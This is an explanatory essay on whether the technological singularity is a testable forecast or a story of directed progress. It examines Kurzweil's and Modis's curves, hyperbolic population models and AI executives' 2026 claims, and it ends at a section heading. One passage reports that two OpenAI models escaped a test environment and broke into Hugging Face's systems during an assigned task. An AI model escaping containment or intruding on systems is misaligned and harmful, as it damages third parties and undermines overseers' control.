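# Is the technological singularity a forecast or a narrative of directed progress?

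## What is a technological singularity, and what would make a claim about it a forecast?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. In most versions, people build an artificial intelligence (AI) that is better than they are at designing AI, it designs a better one, and the process continues beyond human control. The idea dates from the 1950s, and for half a century it was discussed mainly by mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. Since 2025 the heads of several AI companies have taken it up, and some have announced that the singularity has begun.

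Some writers arrive at the idea of a technological singularity by extending a measured trend, such as the price of computing, or by reasoning from a mechanism, such as machines that improve machines. Others present it as the next or last stage of a long story in which matter gives rise to life, life to mind, and mind to technology. Their predictions can look identical but deserve different degrees of trust. Everyone can see when a trend breaks or a mechanism stalls, but writers can fit almost any setback into a story that began with the first cells. Telling the two kinds of prediction apart requires being clear about what "singularity" means and what a forecast is.

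### One word, three ideas

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it is a point where a function stops having a sensible value, as 1/x does when x is zero. Telling the Future, a newsletter on forecasting, describes a singularity in astrophysics as "the physical equivalent of dividing by zero", a place where gravity becomes so strong that the equations of relativity no longer make sense. Nobody outside the surrounding boundary, called the event horizon, can observe what happens inside it. Writers on technology often treat the breakdown and the boundary as interchangeable, although they are different.

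The earliest well-known use of "singularity" for technology is in a 1958 recollection by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, quoted in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009). Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In Ulam's account, von Neumann mentioned neither thinking machines nor a date.

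Later writers used the phrase to mean quite different things. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI and a participant in the debate, sorted these meanings into schools of thought and attributed to each a modest core claim and a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is the claim that technology as a whole has been speeding up and will continue to, because each generation of tools helps to make the next. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil presented the most popular version in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defines the singularity, in a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, as a future period in which technological change becomes so rapid and deep that it permanently transforms human life. In Yudkowsky's account, the core claim of accelerating change is only that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is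 that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

An *intelligence explosion* requires no such general trend. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task, he argued, would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Yudkowsky, who belongs to this school, compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. The outcome depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement triggers on average. If the number is 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in all and the chain dies out. If it stays above 1, the chain keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit.

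The *prediction horizon* is a claim about what we can know. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in a magazine piece of 1983 and an essay of 1993 (Yudkowsky credits him with coining it, but Ulam used it a quarter of a century earlier). Vinge argued that once technology produces minds greater than ours, we reach a point "where our old models must be discarded". The strong version of this claim holds that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it did. But a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict with some confidence that it will win. A horizon of this kind could therefore hide the details of the future and still leave some large outcomes predictable.

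The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong claims contradict one another. Extending the present trend in computer chips to 2099 contradicts the horizon claim, because it makes a prediction about a period that is supposed to be unpredictable. It also contradicts the explosion claim, because machines that design machines would not keep to the pace of human engineers.

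Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature. Besides the three above, he lists technology that speeds up its own development; the mere arrival of superintelligence; a shift to a new form of organisation, such as artificial successors replacing humanity; a crisis caused by growing complexity; the point when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow; and infinite progress in a finite time, which few writers, if any, think plausible. So two people can agree that "the singularity is coming" even if one expects runaway growth and the other expects growth to start slowing.

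### Three shapes of growth

"Acceleration" is also ambiguous, because a quantity can speed up in more than one way. In exponential growth, a quantity grows at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the last. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In the table, all three start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

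| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 4.0 | no finite value |
| 50 | 8.6 | 32 | – |
| 100 | just under 10 | 1,024 | – |

Only the hyperbolic column contains a mathematical singularity. Its doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and infinitely many of them fit in before year 20. The exponential column becomes enormous but has a finite value at every date. Sandberg gives the general rule for knowledge that feeds its own growth:

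X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more. If φ is 1, X grows exponentially. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date; the hyperbolic column has φ equal to 2. If φ is below 1, X keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate.

An exponential curve has no special point, since every stretch of it looks like every other once you change the scale. A writer who uses one to date the singularity therefore has to pick a threshold, such as computers matching the human brain. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a specific date, but hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite then. Sandberg thinks such a formula can fit well for a time, and that the infinity marks where something outside the model has to take over. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to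 dismiss the technological singularity as unphysical merely because infinities are.

Over the first ten years the three columns never differ by more than about 0.1. Someone with a decade of slightly noisy data could not tell which curve it came from, yet the curves diverge sharply within the following decade or two. Physical growth cannot stay exponential forever. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. He finds it less obvious that knowledge has a limit.

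A takeover by machines does not require acceleration either. Sandberg credits Yudkowsky with a scenario in which machine ability rises steadily from a very low level. For a long time people see nothing happening, because they barely notice the difference between one feeble machine and another. When machine ability then crosses the narrow range of human ability at the same steady rate, it looks to them like an explosion.

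### Five tests of a forecast

A forecast is a statement about the future that later events can prove right or wrong. A claim about the singularity needs five things to qualify.

1. A defined event. People who disagree with the forecaster must be able to agree on whether it has happened. "Machines overtake us" does not allow that. "An AI system designs and trains its successor with no human researcher involved" comes close.
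2. A date, or a range of dates. A prediction for "eventually" can never be late.
3. A probability. "Could" is compatible with 1% and with 90%.
4. Stated conditions. Many forecasts assume that there will be no major war and no deliberate slowdown. The forecaster has to state such assumptions beforehand, or else any miss can go down to a condition that nobody had mentioned.
5. An observation that would count against it, preferably one that people could make before the deadline, such as a trend flattening out.

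The probability complicates the last test. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, she has not been proved wrong, since such events should fail to happen three times in ten. The miss still counts against her, and repeated misses count heavily.

According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, traders on the betting site Polymarket in July 2026 saw an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can handle any intellectual task a person can) by the end of the year. This bet has most of what a forecast needs, because it gives an event, a date and a probability, and the result can be checked when the year ends. But it gets this precision by using an announcement as the event. A company can make or withhold an announcement for its own reasons, so the traders may be judging OpenAI's publicity as much as its technology.

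Unlike a forecast, a narrative orders events towards an end and gives each one its meaning as a step on the way, so that stone tools matter because they lead to computers. Delay does a narrative little harm, because the teller can treat a slow decade as an obstacle. Detail makes it more convincing, although each added step can only lower the chance that all of it comes true. A narrative may still be correct, but the teller chose the past events with the ending in mind, so their apparent direction is no evidence about what happens next.

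One text can contain both a forecast and a narrative of directed progress. In his book, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Kurzweil also holds that technology continues biological evolution in a single accelerating process, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. Either the dates or the account of this process could be right even if the other is wrong.

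Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, mixed forecast and narrative in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, which places the reader inside a story. In the same essay he predicted AI systems capable of new scientific insights by 2026 and robots doing tasks in the physical world by 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. The dates make those predictions easier to check, although someone would still have to decide what counts as a new insight. It therefore makes sense to apply the five tests to single claims, because a whole book or author will usually pass on some claims and fail on others.

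### "We are in the singularity"

During 2026 several people who run AI companies began describing the singularity as present rather than future. Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and the AI company xAI, declared early in the year that "we have entered the Singularity" and that "2026 is the year of the Singularity", as Electrek (2026) reports. By the end of January he had softened this to "the very early stages of the singularity", in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) about a social network on which AI programs post messages to one another. In July he again said, "We are in the Singularity".

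Altman joined him on 25 July, saying on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, reject that claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". In *Import AI 477*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2026), he wrote more cautiously of its "early stages". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken only of the "foothills".

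Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's promises, writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of them has defined "singularity," as far as he is aware. Reporters have supplied different definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) takes Altman to mean that AI has reached a threshold at which it can improve itself. IBTimes UK, explaining the same remark, defines the singularity as AI surpassing human intelligence and improving faster than people can predict or control, which is a far larger claim.

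In a January podcast, Musk called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", and LaPresse (2026) reports that he described it as the moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. His answer combines accelerating change, superintelligence and an event horizon, and each of these ideas would need to be checked separately.

Suppose the claim is about accelerating change. Altman says that AI has been advancing along an exponential curve and that no single moment stands out as the tipping point. But on an exponential, 2026 looks like 2016 at a larger scale, so the word "now" gives the listener no information. To make a checkable claim, Altman or Musk would have to name a quantity and say that its percentage growth rate has risen. Such evidence is possible. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares*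 (2026), METR, an independent research organisation, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier. But that estimate covers one company's models over one year, and accelerating change is a claim about technology as a whole.

Quiroz-Gutierrez notices a further difficulty with Altman's gradual version. If the transformation begins while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, each new AI capability may count as another sign of it, leaving no observation that could count against the claim.

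An intelligence explosion is a bolder claim and easier to check. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's *ИИ може да унищожи човечеството* describes what the evidence would look like. AI would take over most of the research cycle while the human share kept falling, gains in one field would carry over to others, and each generation of systems would help build a markedly stronger successor in less and less time. Any of these developments could fail to occur. Musk and Altman spoke too soon by this standard. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reports that parts of the loop were emerging, but that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

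The event behind much of the July excitement does not change that verdict. A few days before Altman's podcast, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that loss of control is one part of what he means by a singularity. The other part is AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. He saw none of that, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The break-in is evidence about how well a company can contain its models, not about whether those models can build better ones.

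The prediction horizon is the hardest of the three to test because it concerns what people cannot know. One could still test it indirectly by tracking the accuracy of forecasts about ordinary matters a year or two ahead. If the world has reached the horizon, these forecasts should become markedly less accurate than they used to be. Musk and Altman have not proposed any such test.

Clark called his Bangkok lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", yet it included a figure for 2030. Anthropic's economists had modelled an extreme scenario in which US output reaches about $44 trillion that year, against $30.77 trillion today, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports. That is a rise of 43%, or a little over 9% a year. Clark made the figure conditional on the technology continuing to improve, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving,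 could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). Of all the statements that the singularity has begun, his gives a sceptic the most to check, because it includes a quantity that governments publish, a year and a condition. But neither report of the lecture gives a probability, and without one a lower figure in 2030 would show only that the extreme scenario had not happened.

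## What do Kurzweil's curves show?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known attempt to date the singularity by extending a trend. He offers two sets of data as evidence that biological evolution and technology form one accelerating process. The first records how much computation $1,000 would buy at different times since about 1900. The second is a chart of great events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them. The two sets measure different things, and his date for the singularity, 2045, comes from the computing data alone.

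### A chain of S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) attributes accelerating progress to two feedback loops. First, people use existing tools to make better ones, as engineers use computers to design faster computers, so progress speeds up. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil calls the combined effect double exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, although the total stays finite at every date.

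Kurzweil argues that each method of computing, or "paradigm", grows exponentially only for a while. Its growth follows an S-curve, and engineers switch to another method when it nears its limits. He counts five paradigms so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the result as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the one before, which add up to constant exponential growth.

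Four such switches have already happened in computing. Kurzweil expects more because he thinks an evolutionary process does not run out of resources the way rabbits in a new habitat do. In his view, each stage supplies better tools for the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep providing new options. This explains why engineers will keep looking for a new method, but it does not show that they will find one in time or that it will improve faster than the old one.

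The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts the argument into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a dollar buys, t time, and c₁ and c₂ constants:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge, W, grows exponentially because its growth rate is proportional to its size. Kurzweil then adds spending on computation, N, which also grows exponentially. The second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂NV, and W grows double exponentially.

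Kurzweil's mathematics is sound, but his conclusion depends on an assumption about how hard new ideas are to find. In Sandberg's rule for knowledge that feeds its own growth, X′ = gX^φ, Kurzweil sets φ to exactly 1. If φ is instead below 1, because engineers find the easy improvements first, an exponentially growing budget produces only ordinary exponential growth in the long run. So only data can settle whether the second exponential exists.

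### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil measured a well-defined quantity, and the trend continued through several changes of technology.

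To project it, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* fits a formula to the twentieth-century machines:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula gives 2.5 billion for 2000, about 10¹⁶ for 2023 and 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025. The 2023 figure matches Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain.

Real hardware has fallen well short of that. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ ordinary 32-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia. That is roughly 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, a thousandth of what the formula gives. Kurzweil could object to the unit, because from 2000 onwards his projection counts the kind of calculation neural networks use, which he reckoned was at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional processor's. Nvidia's highest figure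 for the card, which uses very low-precision arithmetic suited to AI programs, comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ per $1,000, and the formula is still 30 times too high. Adjusting for inflation would less than double the card's figures, and including the price of the rest of the computer would lower them.

The miss looks modest in years, since the formula reaches those two levels in about 2016 and 2020, but the slower pace matters more. Getting from the formula's value for 2000 to the 2025 card takes a doubling every 15 to 21 months on average, depending on which arithmetic one counts. The formula requires a doubling every 11 months by 2025 and every 8 months by 2045. One product cannot settle a trend, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by the choice of product. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting much cheaper in the quarter century after his essay. But the pace has not sped up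 further, which is what one would expect if φ were below 1.

### Where 2045 comes from

The calculation behind the date is short. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, sets it out in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*:

1. All human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computation, according to AI Impacts' list of the steps. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶, as much as all human brains.
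3. Kurzweil does not count this as the singularity, because he thinks it does not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today. Kurzweil puts the singularity there.

Kurzweil chose the threshold of a billion, and a different threshold would give a different date. The table keeps his figure of a trillion dollars a year and his formula.

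| New computing per year, compared with all human brains | Calculations per second needed per $1,000 | Year in Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10¹⁷ | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 10²⁰ | 2034 |
| A million times | 10²³ | 2042 |
| A billion times | 10²⁶ | 2049 |

The appendix's date for the last row, 2049, also differs from the book's main text, which has $1,000 buying that much computing in the mid-2040s. The uncertain growth rate matters more than this difference of a few years. If computing per dollar keeps growing at its average pace from 2000 to 2025, $1,000 will not buy that much until sometime between about 2070 and 2095. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, a commentary on the 2005 forecast, makes the general point that few trends keep the same intensity for twenty years.

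*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. The price data can at best support a billionfold increase in arithmetic. Kurzweil knows that hardware is not enough, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he argues separately that brain scanning would provide effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. The price data are not evidence for or against that claim.

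### The milestone plot

Kurzweil's other data set is a list of major events that starts much earlier, with the origin of life, and includes the first mammals, speech, writing, printing and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, from a gap of two billion years between life and complex cells to one of fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. Kurzweil reads the line as continual acceleration, with biological evolution leading directly into technology.

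An invented list of events can produce the same line if each event is half as old as the one before, for example 10 billion years ago, then 5 billion, then 2.5 billion, and so on.

| Event | Age in years | Years until the next event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 5 billion |
| 2 | 5 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 3 | 2.5 billion | 1.25 billion |
| 11 | 9.8 million | 4.9 million |
| 21 | 9,500 | 4,800 |
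| 31 | 9.3 | 4.7 |

The gap to the next event is always half the event's age, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The gaps shrink towards zero at the present only because the ages do. A compiler can get this pattern by picking about three events from the last ten years, three more from the rest of the last century, three from the rest of the last thousand years, and so on. Someone who did the same in 1500 would have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking towards zero in 1500.

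The real lists look much like the invented one. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil uses, combined several lists into 28 "canonical milestones". *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) reprints them. The more recent ones date from 4,907, 2,437, 1,440, 539, 223, 100, 50 and 5 years before 2000. Over the whole list, from the Big Bang to the internet, each milestone is on average a little over twice as old as the next.

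The line's slope shows that the listed events crowd towards the present, since events spread evenly through time would give a flat line. But it doesn't show why. Important events may really have become more frequent, or people may know and care more about recent ones, as Modis himself suggests in an afterthought. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years. He notes that if importance fades with distance in time, that alone would be enough to produce the exponential pattern.

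Kurzweil argues that the trend does not depend on his own selection of events, because fifteen lists from different sources show it. But all fifteen compilers look back from roughly the same date, so their agreement cannot remove a bias that comes from looking back. The lists are also not all independent. Modis says that only twelve of his fifteen timelines were. He supplied the dates for one himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and one of the weaker sources was a biology professor's class assignment. He further weakened the data by merging events within time buckets that widen with age. One milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, covers both the Cambrian explosion and the first reptiles, which were more than 200 million years apart.

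The plot also doesn't support the date of 2045. If each gap were half the time remaining until then, the line would flatten near the right-hand edge, because 40 years still remained in 2005. The personal computer, dated to 1977, came 28 years before 2005 and 68 years before 2045. The next milestone would therefore come 34 years later if the gaps were halving towards 2045, and 14 years later if they were halving towards 2005. Kurzweil reports a gap of 14 years, so the gaps converge on the year his book was published. Gaps that shrink in proportion to the time remaining are also a sign of hyperbolic growth, not the exponential growth in Kurzweil's law.

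Kurzweil says the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. But he has no unit for a year of progress as clear as a calculation per second, so nobody could check in 2100 whether the prediction had come true.

### Modis and the ceiling

Modis also makes the more familiar objection that every natural growth process that looks exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. His examples include cumulative American oil production, which an exponential fits well from 1859 to 1951 and poorly afterwards.

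He is right that early data cannot rule out a ceiling, but they also cannot show where one would be. In the following table, a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The columns differ only in the ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,700 | 32,800 |
| 20 | 999 | 512,000 | 1,050,000 |

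After five years the columns differ by 3%, less than the error in most historical data. After ten years the effect of the lowest ceiling is obvious, but the other two columns still agree to within 0.1%. Modis calculates that an exponential exceeds the matching S-curve by 11% when the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, by 33% at a quarter and by 100% at half. He takes a 15% gap as the point where people can tell the two apart, which occurs when the S-curve is at 13% of its ceiling. A trend that has not visibly bent therefore has at least a sevenfold increase left, and perhaps far more.

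Modis goes further and argues that only about tenfold growth remains, or fourteenfold at most. To reach this figure, he has to assume that a process cannot seriously affect society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its final size, just as a seedling below a tenth of the tree's height can still be eaten by rabbits. Since computers already affect society, he concludes that they must be near the ceiling. But the mathematics of S-curves does not connect social impact with a fixed fraction of the ceiling, and his examples are processes whose ceilings he had already estimated.

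In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says that he makes the same point about S-curves in his own book. He repeats that single paradigms level off, but that the sequence of paradigms continues until it reaches the physical limits of computation, trillions of times above the present level. Both men therefore expect the curve to bend, but they disagree about when. Modis's ceiling of tenfold growth is a little over three doublings away, and Kurzweil's ceiling of trillionfold growth is about forty. At one doubling a year, counting from 2012, growth would reach Modis's ceiling in three or four years and Kurzweil's in about forty. Deciding between them requires engineering evidence about the next method of computing, because the shape of the curve so far and the principle that all growth ends are consistent with both.

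Kurzweil also dismisses most of Modis's examples as irrelevant. Economic output, car accidents and AIDS deaths are not information technologies, he writes, and the law concerns only the price-performance and capacity of information technologies. This claim is reasonable but much narrower than his earlier ones. In 2001 he applied the law to all of technology and to "any true evolutionary process", and in 2005 he said that the acceleration extended to the size of the economy. The narrow version can be tested against the price data, but the story from the first cells to the singularity depends on the wide version, which Kurzweil left out of his reply to Modis.

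Modis's own S-curve forecast put the ceiling on internet use far too low. In 2005 he announced that the internet rush was over, and in 2012 he wrote that American use had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population. It later rose to about 92%. Modis missed the saturation point even though most of the growth had already happened. Kurzweil had rightly objected that user numbers are bound to saturate and are not a basic measure of communications power. Modis did allow for a new S-curve after about a decade of slow growth. If the later rise counts as a new curve, then 72% was never a ceiling in any useful sense, and Modis has saved his theory in the same way that he objects to when Kurzweil appeals to the next paradigm.

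Modis also fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones. The exponential put the next ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. This did not happen. The S-curve puts the highest rate of change in the 1990s and the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. Modis concedes that the S-curve fits only a little better, and notes that its symmetry would put the end of the universe some 15 billion years from now. The 1990s peak also falls within about a decade of when he drew up the list. If recent events seem crowded together because we are looking back from the present, the peak has the same cause, and his milestones are no better evidence for a slowdown than Kurzweil's are for a singularity.

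### Faster chips and changed lives

Even a flawless price curve would not show how much difference cheap computing makes. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann makes this point in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) by comparing his lifetime with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, antibiotics, most vaccines and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, names the information age and the contraceptive pill as the main changes of his lifetime. He judges that he has seen less progress than she did, even though computing power doubled every 18 to 24 months throughout the information age.

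His comparison also has weaknesses. Like Kurzweil's, it is a personal selection of milestones, though his favors the opposite conclusion, and he made it before generative AI existed. Child mortality is also an awkward measure because it must eventually show a slowdown. After it has fallen by 80%, even eliminating the remaining deaths would look like a smaller achievement.

Even granting these objections, a quantity can still grow exponentially while its effect grows slowly or hardly at all. If each doubling of computing power improves performance on a task by the same amount, exponential growth in computing produces only steady progress. Nordmann gives the example of brain-machine interfaces, through which people could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 by 2006. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected such links to match speech by 2020. They ignored how hard users had to concentrate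 to send each bit. Faster electronics would not reduce that effort without a much better understanding of how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain.

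## Does the long history of growth point to a date?

Kurzweil had to choose the threshold behind his date of 2045, but a hyperbolic curve needs no threshold because it goes to infinity at a particular date. World population and world output both roughly followed such a curve for thousands of years. Several authors have fitted curves to them, or to lists of historical turning points, and found dates from 1921 to 2060. Some expect an explosion, while others think the date only shows that the old pattern has to end.

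### How a formula reaches infinity

Let y be the size of the population, t time, and a and b positive constants:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

This is Sandberg's rule with φ equal to 1 + b. Dividing both sides by y gives a percentage growth rate of a·y^b, which rises as y rises. To find y at any later time, divide by y^(1+b) instead and integrate from a starting value y₀ at time zero:

1/y^b = 1/y₀^b − a·b·t

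The right-hand side falls at a steady pace. When it reaches zero, y is infinite, and that happens at

t* = 1/(a·b·y₀^b)

Since a·y₀^b is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1/(b × the current growth rate). If b is 1 and the population is growing by 2% a year, the population in the model becomes infinite in 50 years.

This shortcut also helps check a claimed hyperbola. The time left has to shrink by one year every year, which requires the growth rate to keep rising. If the rate holds steady, the date stays equally far off, and if the rate falls, the date gets further away.

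### Friday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published the best-known calculation of this kind in the journal *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

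N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent corresponds to a value of about 1.01 for b. In the formula, N becomes infinite 87% of the way through 2026, on Friday, 13 November. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7%, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years.

The three authors also offered a reason for the shape. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope with nature better than a smaller one and grow faster. The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

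The table compares their formula with United Nations estimates. The growth rates are yearly averages over the preceding decade.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth in the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
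| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 9.3% | 1.1% |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reported in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, and from the 1970s it was too low to keep up with the curve. Anyone who checked only the size of the population would have missed this slowdown for twenty years. By 2020 the population was growing about 1% a year, which by the shortcut above put the date of infinite population a century away, further off than it had been in 1960.

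The trend broke because women had fewer children. The worldwide average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures cited by Roodman (2020) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Like the economist Oded Galor, he traces the fall to technology, which made education more valuable and led parents to have fewer children and invest more in each one. Von Foerster and his colleagues had expected technology to keep feeding a growing population, and no worldwide food shortage ended the trend. But they had not expected prosperity to slow the growth, and had called for a deliberate control mechanism to bring families down to a little over two children.

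The article's subtitle made the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. That makes the prediction almost impossible to refute, because any shortfall only shows that the condition failed. But the article also claimed that its date was accurate to within about ten years, which wrongly implied that the condition would hold.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reads their result more charitably. In his view they meant that a pattern many centuries old was about to end, not that the population would become infinite. He dates the departure from the curve to the early 1970s, when growth slowed about half a century before the predicted date. On this reading, the date is a deadline by which the trend must have failed. Such a deadline is mathematically sound, but it can't be used to predict how early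 the trend will fail or whether an explosion or a slowdown will follow.

Forecasters can also move the date when a prediction fails. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the formula, reports that a doomsday around 2100 fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17.

### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller account of why population might grow hyperbolically. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, should improve its technology faster. For most of history, better technology in turn meant more food, and the population grew until people were back near subsistence. A simple version takes two equations, with P for population, A for technology, and c and m for constants:

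(dA/dt)/A = cP

P = mA

The first equation makes technology's growth rate proportional to the number of people. The second makes the number of people proportional to technology, so population has the same growth rate. Therefore dP/dt = cP², which is the hyperbolic equation with b = 1.

Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated b at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, for the period up to 1960. Kremer offered an explanation of past acceleration and did not predict a doomsday date.

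The loop in his mechanism broke after 1970 because people no longer had more children as technology made them richer. The other part of the loop, in which more researchers produce more ideas, could have kept working. Some writers expect AI systems to take the place of the missing people, but that would be a new mechanism and would need its own evidence.

### World output and the year 2047

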